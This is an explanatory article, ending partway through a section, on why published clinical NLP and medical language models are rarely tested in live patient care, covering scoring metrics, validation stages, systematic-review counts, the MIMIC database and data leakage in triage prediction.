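# Why most clinical NLP models are never tested in patient care, and what that means for medical AI

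## Models that read clinical notes, and the stages of testing them

Clinical natural language processing (clinical NLP) is the use of computer models to read or write medical text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries, radiology reports and patient messages. Some of these models consist of rules that experts wrote by hand. Others are large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow instructions to do many tasks. Researchers have published thousands of clinical NLP models, but hospitals have tried very few of them in patient care. This is partly because of the text itself and partly because of what the usual tests measure.

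Hospitals keep this text in the electronic health record (EHR), the software that holds patients' data and notes. Computers can easily count laboratory values and diagnosis codes, but free text and images, which are harder to count, make up 80% of the record, according to *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira, Elyazori and colleagues, 2026), a review of 226 studies. The free text often contains information that the codes miss. Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* that diagnosis codes in Canadian and Australian emergency departments pick up fewer than 40% of self-harm cases. Their group in Melbourne therefore built a model to find these cases in the short notes that nurses type when a patient arrives.

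### What the models do

Here is an invented note of that kind:

> 67F, SOB 2/7, no CP. PHx MS, DVT 2019. ?PE, for CTPA.

Spelled out, the note describes a 67-year-old woman who has had shortness of breath for two days, without chest pain. She has multiple sclerosis and had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) in 2019. The doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and wants a scan of the lung arteries. A model's output for this note would depend on its task.

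| Task | Possible output for this note |
|---|---|
| Extraction | Shortness of breath: present, two days. Chest pain: absent. Deep vein thrombosis: past, 2019. Pulmonary embolism: suspected. |
| Classification | Suspected pulmonary embolism: yes |
| Prediction | Probability of admission to hospital: 0.6 |
| Summarising | Two days of breathlessness in a woman with a previous clot; scan pending. |
| Drafting | A scan request for the doctor to correct and sign |

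Classification labels something that is already true, while prediction concerns a future event. Extraction is by far the most common task in research. Of the 226 cancer studies, 174 included extraction and 115 did nothing else. Only a few used the extracted facts for classification or prediction. Drafting has grown with LLMs and now includes ambient scribes, which turn a spoken consultation into a written note.

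### Why notes are hard to process

The "MS" in the invented note could also mean morphine sulfate, as *Processing of Short-Form Content in Clinical Narratives* points out. A doctor works out the meaning from context without noticing. Radiology and pathology reports are fairly formal, but notes by busy staff are full of private shorthand, half sentences and typing errors. Rozova and colleagues compiled a dictionary of 43,909 misspellings and their corrections, all from one hospital. Their model still put the probability of self-harm at about 0.001 for a true self-harm case in which the nurse had typed "polupharmacy" and "agtiated".

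Doctors spend much of a note ruling things out, which makes negation a harder problem than it looks. One early and widely used tool, NegEx, looks for trigger phrases such as "no" and "denies" near a medical term. It does well on some documents and badly on others. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text*, from 2011, cites an evaluation on pathology reports in which between 19% and 84% of the negations NegEx identified were correct, depending on the section of the report. *Negation's Not Solved*, from 2014, argued that developers can easily tune such tools to one collection of notes, but that the tuning does not necessarily carry over to another. Negation is still a problem for newer models. The Melbourne model gave a probability of 0.99 to a patient whose note mentioned past self-harm and an earlier cut to the wrist, but then stated "no new lacerations".

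Much of the text in clinical notes also repeats earlier entries. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, 2022) searched 104 million notes at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These runs contained 50.1% of all words. A copied statement can be out of date, so a model can extract it accurately and still produce false information. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, 2026) checked the copied passages in 173 notes by junior doctors in an Oregon intensive care unit against orders, drug charts and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of the notes. One note contained the words "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-ray studies in the past 24 hours.

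Clinical notes also vary with local habits. Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model*, adapted one set of rules for finding patients with unstable housing to three American health systems. The rules missed patients whose notes gave only the name of a particular shelter, and they raised false alarms on form text such as "homelessness: no". Notes can also change within a single hospital. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* describes a study of two Mayo Clinic sites that changed their EHR software. The study found that the structure of the notes changed too, enough to affect whether language models built on the old notes still worked. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later used on is called dataset shift.

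### How researchers score a model

A model usually gives each note a score between 0 and 1, and its developers choose a threshold above which the model issues an alert. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that the model flags. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of its alerts that are correct. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A small change in the threshold can determine whether a borderline case is flagged. The Melbourne model, for example, missed a patient with a deep self-inflicted cut because the score was 0.3215 and the threshold was 0.3225.

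A lower threshold raises sensitivity and usually lowers PPV, so many papers report F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × PPV × sensitivity / (PPV + sensitivity)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It weights missed cases and false alerts equally, though clinics seldom consider them equally bad. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

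Positive predictive value (PPV) depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients tested. For example, suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is run on 1,000 records.

| | Half the records are cases | 2% of the records are cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 20 |
| Cases the model finds | 450 | 18 |
| False alerts | 50 | 98 |
| PPV | 450 of 500, or 90% | 18 of 116, or about 15.5% |

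The model is the same in both columns, but the second includes far more healthy people whom it can wrongly flag. F1 therefore drops from 0.90 to about 0.26. AUROC stays the same because it compares cases with non-cases and does not depend on how many there are of each.

Researchers often build test sets in which half the examples are cases, because rare cases are expensive to collect. Hatef and colleagues did this at Johns Hopkins and reported a PPV of 0.73, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.69. Only 3.8% of all the patients there who had answered a housing question had reported a problem. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, PPV at that rate would be about 10%, or nine wrong alerts for each right one, and a social worker would probably stop using the alerts.

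### From stored records to live patients

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2026 paper on choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages of testing: internal validation, external validation, a silent trial, an early study in live use, a randomised trial and surveillance afterwards. These stages would work equally well for models that read clinical notes.

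Internal validation tests a model on records held back from the same source that supplied the training data. It checks only whether the model has learned a pattern or memorised its examples. Rozova and colleagues trained on 80% of the notes from the Royal Melbourne Hospital for 2012 to 2017 and tested on the other 20%, where PPV and sensitivity were both 0.79. The training and test notes in such a split share the same nurses, templates and abbreviations, so a good result cannot show that the model will work elsewhere, or even at the same hospital a few years later.

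Researchers need external validation to learn whether a model works on records from a different institution or population. The Melbourne group tested its model on notes from a regional hospital 150 km away and on the original hospital's notes from the next four years.

| Test of the Melbourne model | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, same years | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Same hospital, next four years | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
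| Regional hospital | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The share of alerts that were wrong rose from 21% to 29% at the regional hospital, which the AUROC does not show. This was apparently because self-harm there more often meant an overdose of medicines, which nurses describe in different words. Retraining on the hospital's own notes restored the original performance, but only with six years of notes, and the group estimated the labelling at 6,320 hours of work.

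Models sometimes work well outside the hospital where they were developed. In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, rules from the Mayo Clinic for reading hip-replacement operation notes performed strongly at two other hospitals, and local adjustments improved them further. Notes on a single standard operation may be easier for a model to interpret than nurses' notes, which can be about anything. For either kind of note, success at a second hospital does not guarantee success at a third.

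Both kinds of validation test a model on real patient data without using it in patient care. The field's terms can obscure this. Rozova and colleagues call their test on later years "prospective", but they used stored notes from 2018 to 2021, and the word means only that these were newer than the training notes. Kayira and colleagues describe health records as "real-world data" in a review that found no study of a model's effect in real-world practice. To tell whether a study tested clinical use, readers can check whether a clinician or patient received the model's output while there was still a decision to make.

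The silent trial is a borderline case of testing in patient care, because the model runs on live patient data but its output stays hidden from those giving care. It tests the data supply as much as the model: whether the data arrive in time, in the expected form, and from the mix of patients actually being treated. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues ran a model that reads kidney ultrasound images of infants, and its AUROC fell from 0.90 on stored images to 0.50, which is chance. Most of the loss came from the file format, since the training images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG. After the team converted them, AUROC recovered to 0.85. A new note template could plausibly do similar damage to a model that reads text. Silent trials have no settled standard, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that researchers differ even in what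 they call them ("shadow mode" is another name). A silent trial cannot show how people respond to the output, because nobody has seen it.

A pilot shows the output to a limited number of clinicians or patients and is the first stage that counts as live deployment. The team can find out whether staff open and understand the alerts, how often they overrule them, and whether they start to accept wrong suggestions because a computer made them. The DECIDE-AI reporting guidelines cover these early studies. *Beyond Time Saved* also applies them to ambient scribes, on the grounds that scribes too change while in use and need safety monitoring. Pilots are usually too small to measure effects on patients' health. Many also lack a fair comparison group, and enthusiasts tend to volunteer first.

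A controlled trial compares care with and without the model, preferably by assigning patients, clinicians or clinics at random. *AI as an intervention*, from 2025, argues that developers should treat a model like any other treatment and judge it by what happens to patients. On that view, a model with a high AUROC may still be useless if doctors already knew the information it provided or could not act on it. Here, clinical validation means evidence from live use about a model's effects on decisions, work or health, and a randomised trial is its strongest form. Such trials are expensive, though, and the result covers only one version of a model in the places that took part. A trial of ordinary size can also miss a rare harm.

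Monitoring checks whether performance holds up for as long as the model runs. An overall average can hide a decline. At the regional hospital in the Australian study, overall sensitivity was 0.73, but the quarterly figures began to fall in the second half of 2020 and kept falling. Monitoring can also count a useful alert as an error, because when an alert leads a doctor to prevent the event that the model predicted, the record shows a false alarm. Monitoring alone also cannot establish that the model caused a change in patients' health, since staffing, treatments and the patients themselves change over the same months.

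### A text system in hospital use in the 1990s

None of these stages requires recent technology. In the 1990s, Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York routinely used MedLEE, a rule-based system that turned the free text of radiology reports into coded findings. One use was to help identify patients who might have tuberculosis, since they need to be isolated before they infect others and doctors sometimes overlook them. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* describes how the hospital's automated protocol combined MedLEE's findings from chest X-ray reports with laboratory and pharmacy data that suggested a weakened immune system.

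The hospital first tested the protocol on stored records of 171 patients from 1992 and 1993, where it would have flagged 27 whom clinicians had not isolated. It then evaluated the protocol on new admissions from July 1995 to July 1996. *Respiratory Isolation of Tuberculosis Patients Using Clinical Guidelines* (1998) reports that clinicians isolated 30 of the 43 patients with tuberculosis that year and that the computer identified four more. Those four patients are a small number from one hospital, and the study measured isolation rather than infections prevented.

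## How many published models have been tested in patient care

Several research groups have counted how many published clinical NLP models are tested beyond stored records. They agree that few models are tested on data from a second institution and that very few reach patients. They agree less on what counts as reaching patients, and their counts miss some of the software that hospitals use. The most detailed recent count concerns cancer.

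### The cancer studies

Kayira and colleagues searched four databases for English-language studies, published between January 2014 and 8 March 2024, that applied NLP to clinical notes about cancer. They found 7,964 records after removing duplicates. Two reviewers rejected 7,607 of these based on title and abstract, read the other 357 papers in full, and kept 226. The number of papers published per year grew from 4 in 2014 to 43 in 2023.

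Of the 226 studies, 161 (71.2%) used records from a single institution. Another 62 used records from several institutions in one country, and none combined records from two countries. The data sets were also small. Among the studies that reported their size, the median training set had 838 documents and the median test set had 300.

Only 21 of the 226 studies (9.3%) tested a model on outside records. This is a minimum, because about 47 others did not include enough information to tell. Some of those 47 used existing tools whose developers had described the testing elsewhere. Excluding all 47 raises the share to 11.7% (21 of 179). If all 47 had tested a model on outside records, the share would be 30% (68 of 226).

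Live use was much rarer. In 224 studies (99.1%), researchers only evaluated a proof of concept in a research setting. In one of the other two, Yu and colleagues (2021) piloted software that extracts Gleason scores, which grade how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. In the other, Biron and colleagues (2014) described a patient-record search tool that had just entered routine use at the Léon Bérard cancer centre in France. Their paper covers which specialties searched the records and for what purposes. None of the 226 studies measured an effect on care.

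The nearest thing to evidence of benefit comes from 25 studies that compared a model with the hospital's existing method for the same task, in a research setting. Some models found relevant patients whom the coded data had missed, and others extracted facts faster than staff. In one study, clinical audits needed fewer clinicians. These results suggest a tool is worth trying, but they cannot show whether busy staff would use it or notice its mistakes.

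The count has some weaknesses. The two reviewers agreed only moderately on which papers to include, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.54 for abstracts and 0.58 for full papers. Kayira and colleagues attributed this partly to authors who use "clinical notes" for any medical document. They also left out studies that used only radiology or pathology reports, so a system like MedLEE would not have qualified. Only two of the 226 studies used an LLM, so the figures describe the generation of models before ChatGPT.

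### Other fields

Reviewers in other parts of medicine have made similar counts. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveys models for emergency departments. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing* (Murphy, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of models that search hospital notes for harm from medicines. *Direct Clinical Applications of Natural Language Processing in Common Neurological Disorders* (Lefkovitz, Walsh and colleagues, 2024) covers neurology, and *Emerging applications of NLP and large language models in gastroenterology and hepatology* (Omar, Nassar and colleagues, 2025) covers diseases of the gut and liver.

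Two further reviews concern general-purpose tools. *Natural language processing algorithms for mapping clinical text fragments onto ontology concepts* (Kersloot, van Putten and colleagues, 2020) covers models that match phrases to entries in a standard medical vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" receive the same code. *Clinical named entity recognition and relation extraction using natural language processing* (Fraile Navarro, Ijaz and colleagues, 2023) covers models that extract every diagnosis, symptom or treatment in a text, whatever the disease.

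| Review | Field | Period | Studies | External validation | Reported use outside research testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kayira and colleagues | Cancer notes | 2014 to March 2024 | 226 | 21 (9.3%) | 2 (0.9%) |
| Srirag and colleagues | Emergency departments | Review published 2026 | 46 | – | 0 |
| Murphy and colleagues | Adverse drug events | 2011 to July 2021 | 29 | 1 (3.4%) | 0 |
| Lefkovitz and colleagues | Neurology | To May 2022 | 41 | 7 (17.1%) | 3 (7.3%) |
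| Omar and colleagues | Gut and liver disease | To April 2024 | 57 | 5 (8.8%) | – |
| Kersloot and colleagues | Mapping text to vocabularies | To December 2019 | 77 | 9 (11.7%) | 10 (13.0%) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | General extraction | 2010 to June 2022 | 94 | – | 3 (3.2%) |

A dash means there is no comparable count. Omar and colleagues report five externally validated studies in their text but list six in their table. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give their three studies as 5% of 94, but three out of 94 is 3.2%.

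External validation is uncommon in every field where it has been counted. Of the 77 studies that Kersloot and colleagues reviewed, 23 described an algorithm as generalisable, but only five of those had tested it on outside data. These 77 studies are also the stronger part of that literature, since the reviewers had already excluded 68 papers that described an algorithm without evaluating it.

Good scores on stored text can still make reviewers too optimistic. Omar and colleagues judge that some applications "seem ready for immediate clinical use". One of their examples is a rule-based system that searched millions of stored reports for fatty liver disease, with a PPV of 99.7%. It identified 42,083 patients from imaging reports alone, but the study doesn't show whether their doctors already knew about the disease, or whether a clinic could do anything useful with a list that long.

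The last column of the table is the least reliable, because the reviewers used different definitions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted any piloting, trial or routine use in a clinical setting. Their three cases are a platform that turned notes into structured data for a service that identifies groups of patients, a tool that its developers ran on 964,105 stored records, and MedCAT, a text-tagging tool that its developers validated in three London hospitals. No clinician receives the output while treating a patient in any of these descriptions.

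The ten systems that Kersloot and colleagues list as implemented are similarly mixed. The Portuguese health ministry used one to track causes of death, and another was part of a system for reporting drug reactions. Two counted as implemented because other papers in the same review had used them. The reviewers marked another, for heart ultrasound reports, as "not yet" in their own table.

The neurology reviewers name three studies that went beyond retrospective development. One used its model for epidemiology, comparing the number of strokes in imaging reports before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Another retrained a model as new information came in, to identify people with epilepsy who might benefit from surgery. Only the third, by Sung and colleagues in Taiwan, evaluated the deployment of a tool for a treatment decision: whether a stroke patient could receive a clot-dissolving drug.

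Reviewers can disagree about the same paper. Kersloot and colleagues' list gives no information about use for Sung's 2018 study. Conversely, it records the system in a 2019 German study of colorectal cancer notes, by Becker and colleagues, as in use and as having improved patients' care. Omar and colleagues class that study as a retrospective analysis and report only the system's accuracy on stored notes. Because the reviews include some of the same studies, adding up the rows of the table would count those studies twice.

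### Large language models

The research on LLMs is newer and much larger. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies from January 2022 to September 2025. They used LLMs to help with the review because there were too many studies to sort by hand. The studies fall into three groups.

| Material used to test the LLM | Studies | Share |
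|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37.0% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40.3% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 22.7% |

Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, which is 1.8% of that group and 0.4% of all 4,609 studies. At least a quarter of the studies had a sample size below 30.

An earlier review, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, found a much lower share. Bedi and colleagues examined 519 studies of LLMs in health care that had appeared by February 2024 and found that 5%, or about 26, used real patient data. The difference between the two results doesn't by itself show that the share more than quadrupled.

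Some of the difference may be genuine, since hospitals needed time after the release of ChatGPT to set up secure access to LLMs. But the two groups searched different periods, with different inclusion criteria and their own definitions of "real patient data". A test question adapted from an actual case could be classified either way. Also, if the classification by Chen and colleagues wrongly put just 5% of the exam-style and simulated studies in the real-data group, those errors would account for 178 of the 1,048. To measure a trend, someone would have to apply the same definitions to both periods.

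Neither percentage measures use in patient care. A researcher who asks an LLM to summarise last year's notes is using real patient data but isn't testing the model in patient care. In *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*, Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in live clinical work, excluding simulations and tests without deployment. By April 2025 they had found four.

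In one of the four, a Chinese hospital used LLMs to extract data from its records. The better model cut transcription time by 80.7%, but its accuracy on free text was only 77%. In another, researchers randomly assigned 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres to a reception nurse alone or to a nurse working with a chatbot. Repeated questions fell from 14.4% to 3.2% with the chatbot. In a British study of group therapy, the dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower among patients given an app based on GPT-4 than among those given standard worksheets, although only 19.3% were still engaging with the app by week six. The fourth was about drafted replies to patients' messages. None of these models was used to advise doctors on a diagnosis or a choice of drug, which seems to be the focus of most exam-style research.

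The count of four is probably too low. Artsi and colleagues required each paper to match several groups of search terms, and the only terms for study type were "original research", "observational study", "clinical study" and "implementation study". A paper that described a randomised trial without using any of those phrases would not have matched. The reviewers also checked reference lists and similar articles, which would have found some of the missed papers, but they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work. The 19 randomised trials that Chen and colleagues found by September 2025 also suggest an undercount, though some may have appeared after April and others may have taken place outside routine care.

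### A "real-world implementation" on past cases

Searching for words such as "real-world" and "implementation" can also bring in studies that never involved patient care. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. The team wanted GPT-4 to draft two sections of the discharge summary, which tells a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and what needs to happen next.

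Four junior doctors picked 52 hospital stays from 2023, all involving patients they had helped treat. The team removed names and dates from the notes and kept the notes in a secure research environment. It used 43 cases to develop the instructions for GPT-4 and held back nine for the final test. A doctor then read each draft alongside the notes and answered the question "would you be willing to sign your name to it?"

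For the nine test cases, three answers were "yes", five were "yes, with minor changes" and one was "no". The team reports this as 89% positive, but with nine cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%. The doctors judged the clinical summary accurate in seven of the nine cases. Only one doctor read each draft, so the results don't show how much a second doctor would have agreed.

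All 52 patients had gone home long before GPT-4 produced any drafts. No doctor sent a draft to a family doctor, and no patient's follow-up depended on one. Nobody received the output while there was still a decision to make, so by the previous section's test this was a study on stored records. "Real-world" in the title describes the notes, which came from an ordinary hospital system and included its gaps and abbreviations. Carenzo and colleagues treat safe implementation in a clinical setting as a future step and ask for a larger evaluation.

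In three of the nine test cases, the reviewing doctor said that the notes were insufficient and that they would need to consult the team that had treated the patient. On a busy ward, a doctor with a fluent draft on the screen might consult the team or might just sign, and only live use could show which. GPT-4 might also put events in order more accurately in live use, because removing the dates from the test notes had made that harder.

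### What the counts miss

All these reviews count papers, which is an imprecise way to count models. A team may publish a prototype one year and report on its use several years later, in a journal that a search for NLP methods misses. The review then counts the prototype as unused. Kersloot and colleagues found one such case, a 2011 system whose developers had described its use in a separate paper. Counting papers can also overstate the share in use, since one paper may contain several models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues counted 154 machine-learning methods and implementations in their 94 studies, and a count by model would make the share in use even smaller.

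Many papers were also never meant to lead to a product. Of those 94 studies, 45 were direct entries in research competitions, where teams compete for the best score on the same annotated notes. Only 14 addressed a clearly defined clinical or information task. In the reviews of drug harms, nine of the 29 studies also used one collection of 505 notes from a 2018 competition. Nobody tested these models on patients, but that is hardly a fault in a paper about a better way to recognise drug names.

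The same problem affects the emergency department survey. Srirag and colleagues classify 19 of the 46 papers they reviewed as only adjacent to emergency care, meaning the methods might transfer but nobody had evaluated them there. One model in the set runs on a live online consultation service but counts as not deployed because the service is not an emergency department. Only one study in the survey collected its data alongside live care.

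Research with no clinical aim cannot explain most of the gap between published and tested models, at least in neurology. Lefkovitz and colleagues included only studies with a direct clinical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment, and excluded those that used text only to assemble patients for research. Of the 41 studies that remained, 38 (93%) went no further than retrospective development.

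Reviews are also slow. Kayira and colleagues closed their search in March 2024 and published in May 2026. The 43 papers from 2023 had at most 15 months to lead to a published trial, and most hospitals would need longer to approve one. The delay matters even more for LLMs. The four live studies that Artsi and colleagues found used models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since outperformed, and there are almost certainly more randomised trials now than there were in September 2025.

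The largest gap is software that hospitals use without publishing a test of it, which reviews mostly miss. CogStack, for example, gathers text from a hospital's record systems and makes it searchable, and MedCAT then tags the medical terms with standard codes. According to *Natural language processing data services for healthcare providers*, CogStack runs at three National Health Service (NHS) trusts, the public bodies that manage hospitals: King's College Hospital, Guy's and St Thomas', and South London and Maudsley. *Deployment of a Free-Text Analytics Platform* (Noor, Roguski and colleagues, 2022) describes another installation at University College London Hospitals.

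In the Macquarie review, this whole operation appears as one paper out of 94, the one on the development of MedCAT. CogStack's developers have at least written about it. If a hospital builds something similar, or a company sells its software, without publishing a study, every review will miss it. Regulators' lists of cleared devices include only some of this unpublished work.

Staff in these hospitals use CogStack mostly behind the scenes, for audits, research and clinical coding, which converts records into the standard codes that hospitals need for planning and payment. An NHS coding department of 25 to 30 people typically handles more than 20,000 cases a month, so even modest help could save a lot of labour. King's College Hospital has also used MedCAT to remove identifying details from more than two million documents. Clinicians have made 26,086 annotations to train the model on how their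 departments write.

Researchers have discussed uses closer to patient care for years. The developers' 2018 paper, *CogStack*, named near real-time alerts as a valuable use of such a platform. In 2022, *Automated clinical coding* described a plan to connect MedCAT to the record software at University College London Hospitals, where it would extract diagnoses, symptoms and medicines from new notes. Clinicians would see the output during care and spend less time on documentation. A 2025 paper, *Automating the extraction of otology symptoms from clinic letters*, describes CogStack as integrated into the same hospitals and uses it for a methods study on finding ear symptoms in letters.

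CogStack is therefore good evidence that hospitals use more clinical NLP than the reviews suggest. It is much weaker evidence that anyone has tested these models in patient care, because an error in an audit or a research data set does not affect a patient as directly as a wrong alert would.

### How much the corrections change

Even with generous allowances for these gaps, about 85% of the cancer studies would still describe something that nobody had tried in care. Kayira and colleagues found two systems in a pilot or in routine use. If they missed nine more for each one they found, there would be 20 such systems among 244 studies, or 8%. If half of the original 226 studies also had no clinical purpose and were excluded, the share would rise to 20 of 131, or 15%. Both assumptions are guesses that favour the models.

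None of the 226 studies measured an effect in practice, so the number with clinical validation stays at zero even after excluding those without a clinical purpose. Only studies missing from the 226 could raise it. Systems like CogStack add little evidence of clinical validation, because a hospital can run software for years without comparing its patients' care with and without it.

The evidence on LLMs is a little better because some randomised trials exist. Even if Chen and colleagues had missed four out of every five, the true number would be 95, or about 2% of the studies they found. All of these percentages are shares of published papers, so they don't support claims about hospitals, such as "99% of clinical NLP is not in use". To learn what share of the software now running in hospitals has been properly tested, someone would have to ask the hospitals for a list of what they run.

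## The MIMIC hospital records: research on one hospital's notes

Many of the records that researchers use to build and evaluate clinical NLP models come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The hospital and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology release them as a database called MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care). *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of peer-reviewed papers are based on MIMIC.

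### What MIMIC contains and who can use it

The current generation, MIMIC-IV, covers adults who came to the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit from 2008 onwards. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with 180,733 patients and 431,231 hospital stays up to 2019. This version holds laboratory results, orders, medicines, billing codes and two kinds of free text: discharge summaries and radiology reports.

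Before releasing the records, the MIMIC team removes the 18 kinds of identifier listed in American privacy rules, such as names and locations. It also shifts all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so an admission from 2012 might appear under the year 2150, but the gap between two blood tests stays correct. The team runs two programs to find identifying details in the free text and replaces anything either program flags with three underscores. Schwethelm and colleagues found that the programs had also deleted harmless medical terms and parts of headings, leaving fragments such as "Discharge ___", which could be the heading for either the patient's condition or their destination.

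Access to MIMIC is free. Researchers take a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement to protect the data and not to share them or try to identify anyone. They can then get the files from PhysioNet, an online repository. Schwethelm and colleagues needed no new ethics approval for their work. A computer scientist with no connection to a hospital can therefore work on hundreds of thousands of real discharge summaries, which is probably the main reason so many do.

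The other usual way to test these models is in shared tasks, a series of research competitions in which teams work on the same annotated notes. The series began as i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and continues as n2c2 (National NLP Clinical Challenges). In the 2018 n2c2 task, teams had to identify medicines and the harms they had caused in 505 MIMIC discharge summaries. Nine of the drug-harm studies in the previous section used these same notes.

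Shared tasks are popular because marking notes by hand is slow and expensive. Schwethelm and colleagues list three other hand-marked collections of discharge summaries, which contain only 451, 511 and 718 notes. A team that uses a shared collection can skip the marking and compare its score directly with everyone else's. MIMIC has also influenced which languages researchers study. Of the 46 emergency-department papers that Srirag and colleagues surveyed, 32 used English, which they attribute largely to the availability of MIMIC and similar public data.

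### What the records leave out

A doctor writes a discharge summary at the end of the stay, when the diagnosis is usually known. Schwethelm and colleagues acknowledge that the summary may leave out misleading findings, rival explanations and the doctors' uncertainty at the time. A model tested on these summaries therefore gets a clearer account of the case than the doctors had during the stay. MIMIC-IV's notes also include no nurses' notes or daily progress notes, where much of that uncertainty would appear.

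Some of the timing is missing too. Hospital laboratories usually report interim results while they grow bacteria from a patient's sample, and doctors often have to choose an antibiotic from these. Johnson and colleagues included only the final result. They also moved each patient's dates by a different amount, so researchers can't tell which patients were in the emergency department on the same night. As a result, researchers can't count how many alerts a model would send one nurse during a busy shift, although they can count alerts per thousand patients.

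The MIMIC team also removed the social history section from the summaries because it carried a higher risk of identifying patients. Doctors normally record a patient's living situation there, so a housing model like the one by Hatef and colleagues would lose much of its evidence.

Even a perfect copy of the records would describe only the care patients received. If a model recommends a scan that nobody ordered in 2015, the database cannot show what the scan would have found, whether the doctor would have followed the advice, or whether the patient would have done better.

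### How later information leaks into a test

Stored records can also make a model look better than it is. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes data leakage as training or testing a model with information that would be unavailable at the moment of prediction. Emergency triage is a clear example. A triage nurse decides within minutes how urgently a new arrival needs a doctor, usually on a five-level scale where level 1 is the most urgent. Here is an invented visit:

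| Time | Entry in the record | Known to the triage nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Man, 58, "heavy" feeling in chest since lunch | Yes |
| 14:05 | Pulse and blood pressure; nurse assigns level 2 | Yes |
| 14:12 | Moved to the resuscitation area | No |
| 15:30 | Blood test shows damage to the heart | No |
| 19:10 | Heart attack; admitted to cardiology | No |

The nurse chose level 2 using only the first entry and the vital signs. Staff added the rest of the record over the next five hours. Months later, a researcher exports the completed record, hides the triage level and uses a model to predict it. During training, the model learns that words such as "resuscitation" and "cardiology" tend to go with level 2. It scores well on the held-back records because they contain the same words. The model would not have those words at 14:05 on a live shift, because nobody has written them yet.

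Such giveaway phrases can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose 60 of 100 urgent patients have one in their completed record. A model that finds all 60, and half of the other 40, has a sensitivity of 80%. At the triage desk, before these phrases are written, the same model might find only half of all urgent patients. External validation might not reveal the problem, since the second hospital's stored records would also be complete.

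Srirag and colleagues report that triage studies typically use records of this kind. They conclude that this inflates accuracy, but they don't say by how much. They also criticise most of these studies for counting all errors equally, so that placing a level 1 patient at level 5 counts no more against a model than placing the patient at level 2.

The usual remedy is to reconstruct the information available at the time of the prediction and give the model only that. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026), a study of three Australian hospitals, used only the short note that a nurse enters at triage, which cannot contain the result of a later blood test. A newer triage benchmark, EHR2Dial-Triage, records when in the conversation each fact about the patient becomes available.

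Removing the final diagnosis from a discharge summary may not hide it, because a description of the treatment for a rare disease can be enough to identify the disease. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance* tested LLMs partly on 15 cases from an older version of MIMIC. The researchers processed the notes to hide the diagnosis, but conceded that the remaining text might still make it obvious.

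Predicting when a patient will go home is harder still. Developers often filter notes by time, exclude discharge summaries or delete explicit discharge terms, but *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) argues that these steps miss indirect signs. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that notes can reflect decisions and expected discharge dates before anyone formally records them. If a nurse writes on Wednesday that "daughter will collect Thursday", a model can correctly predict a Thursday discharge. This isn't strictly leakage, because the note was available on Wednesday, but the prediction is of little use because staff already knew.

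### Moving a text system to another hospital

Mayo Clinic researchers tested how well a system that searches children's records for signs of asthma works on another hospital's notes. They moved it to Sanford Children's Hospital, which used different record software, and compared the records of 298 children from each hospital. The two hospitals' notes described much the same medical ideas in rather different words. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored 0.97 for asthma-related concepts but only 0.67 for vocabulary.

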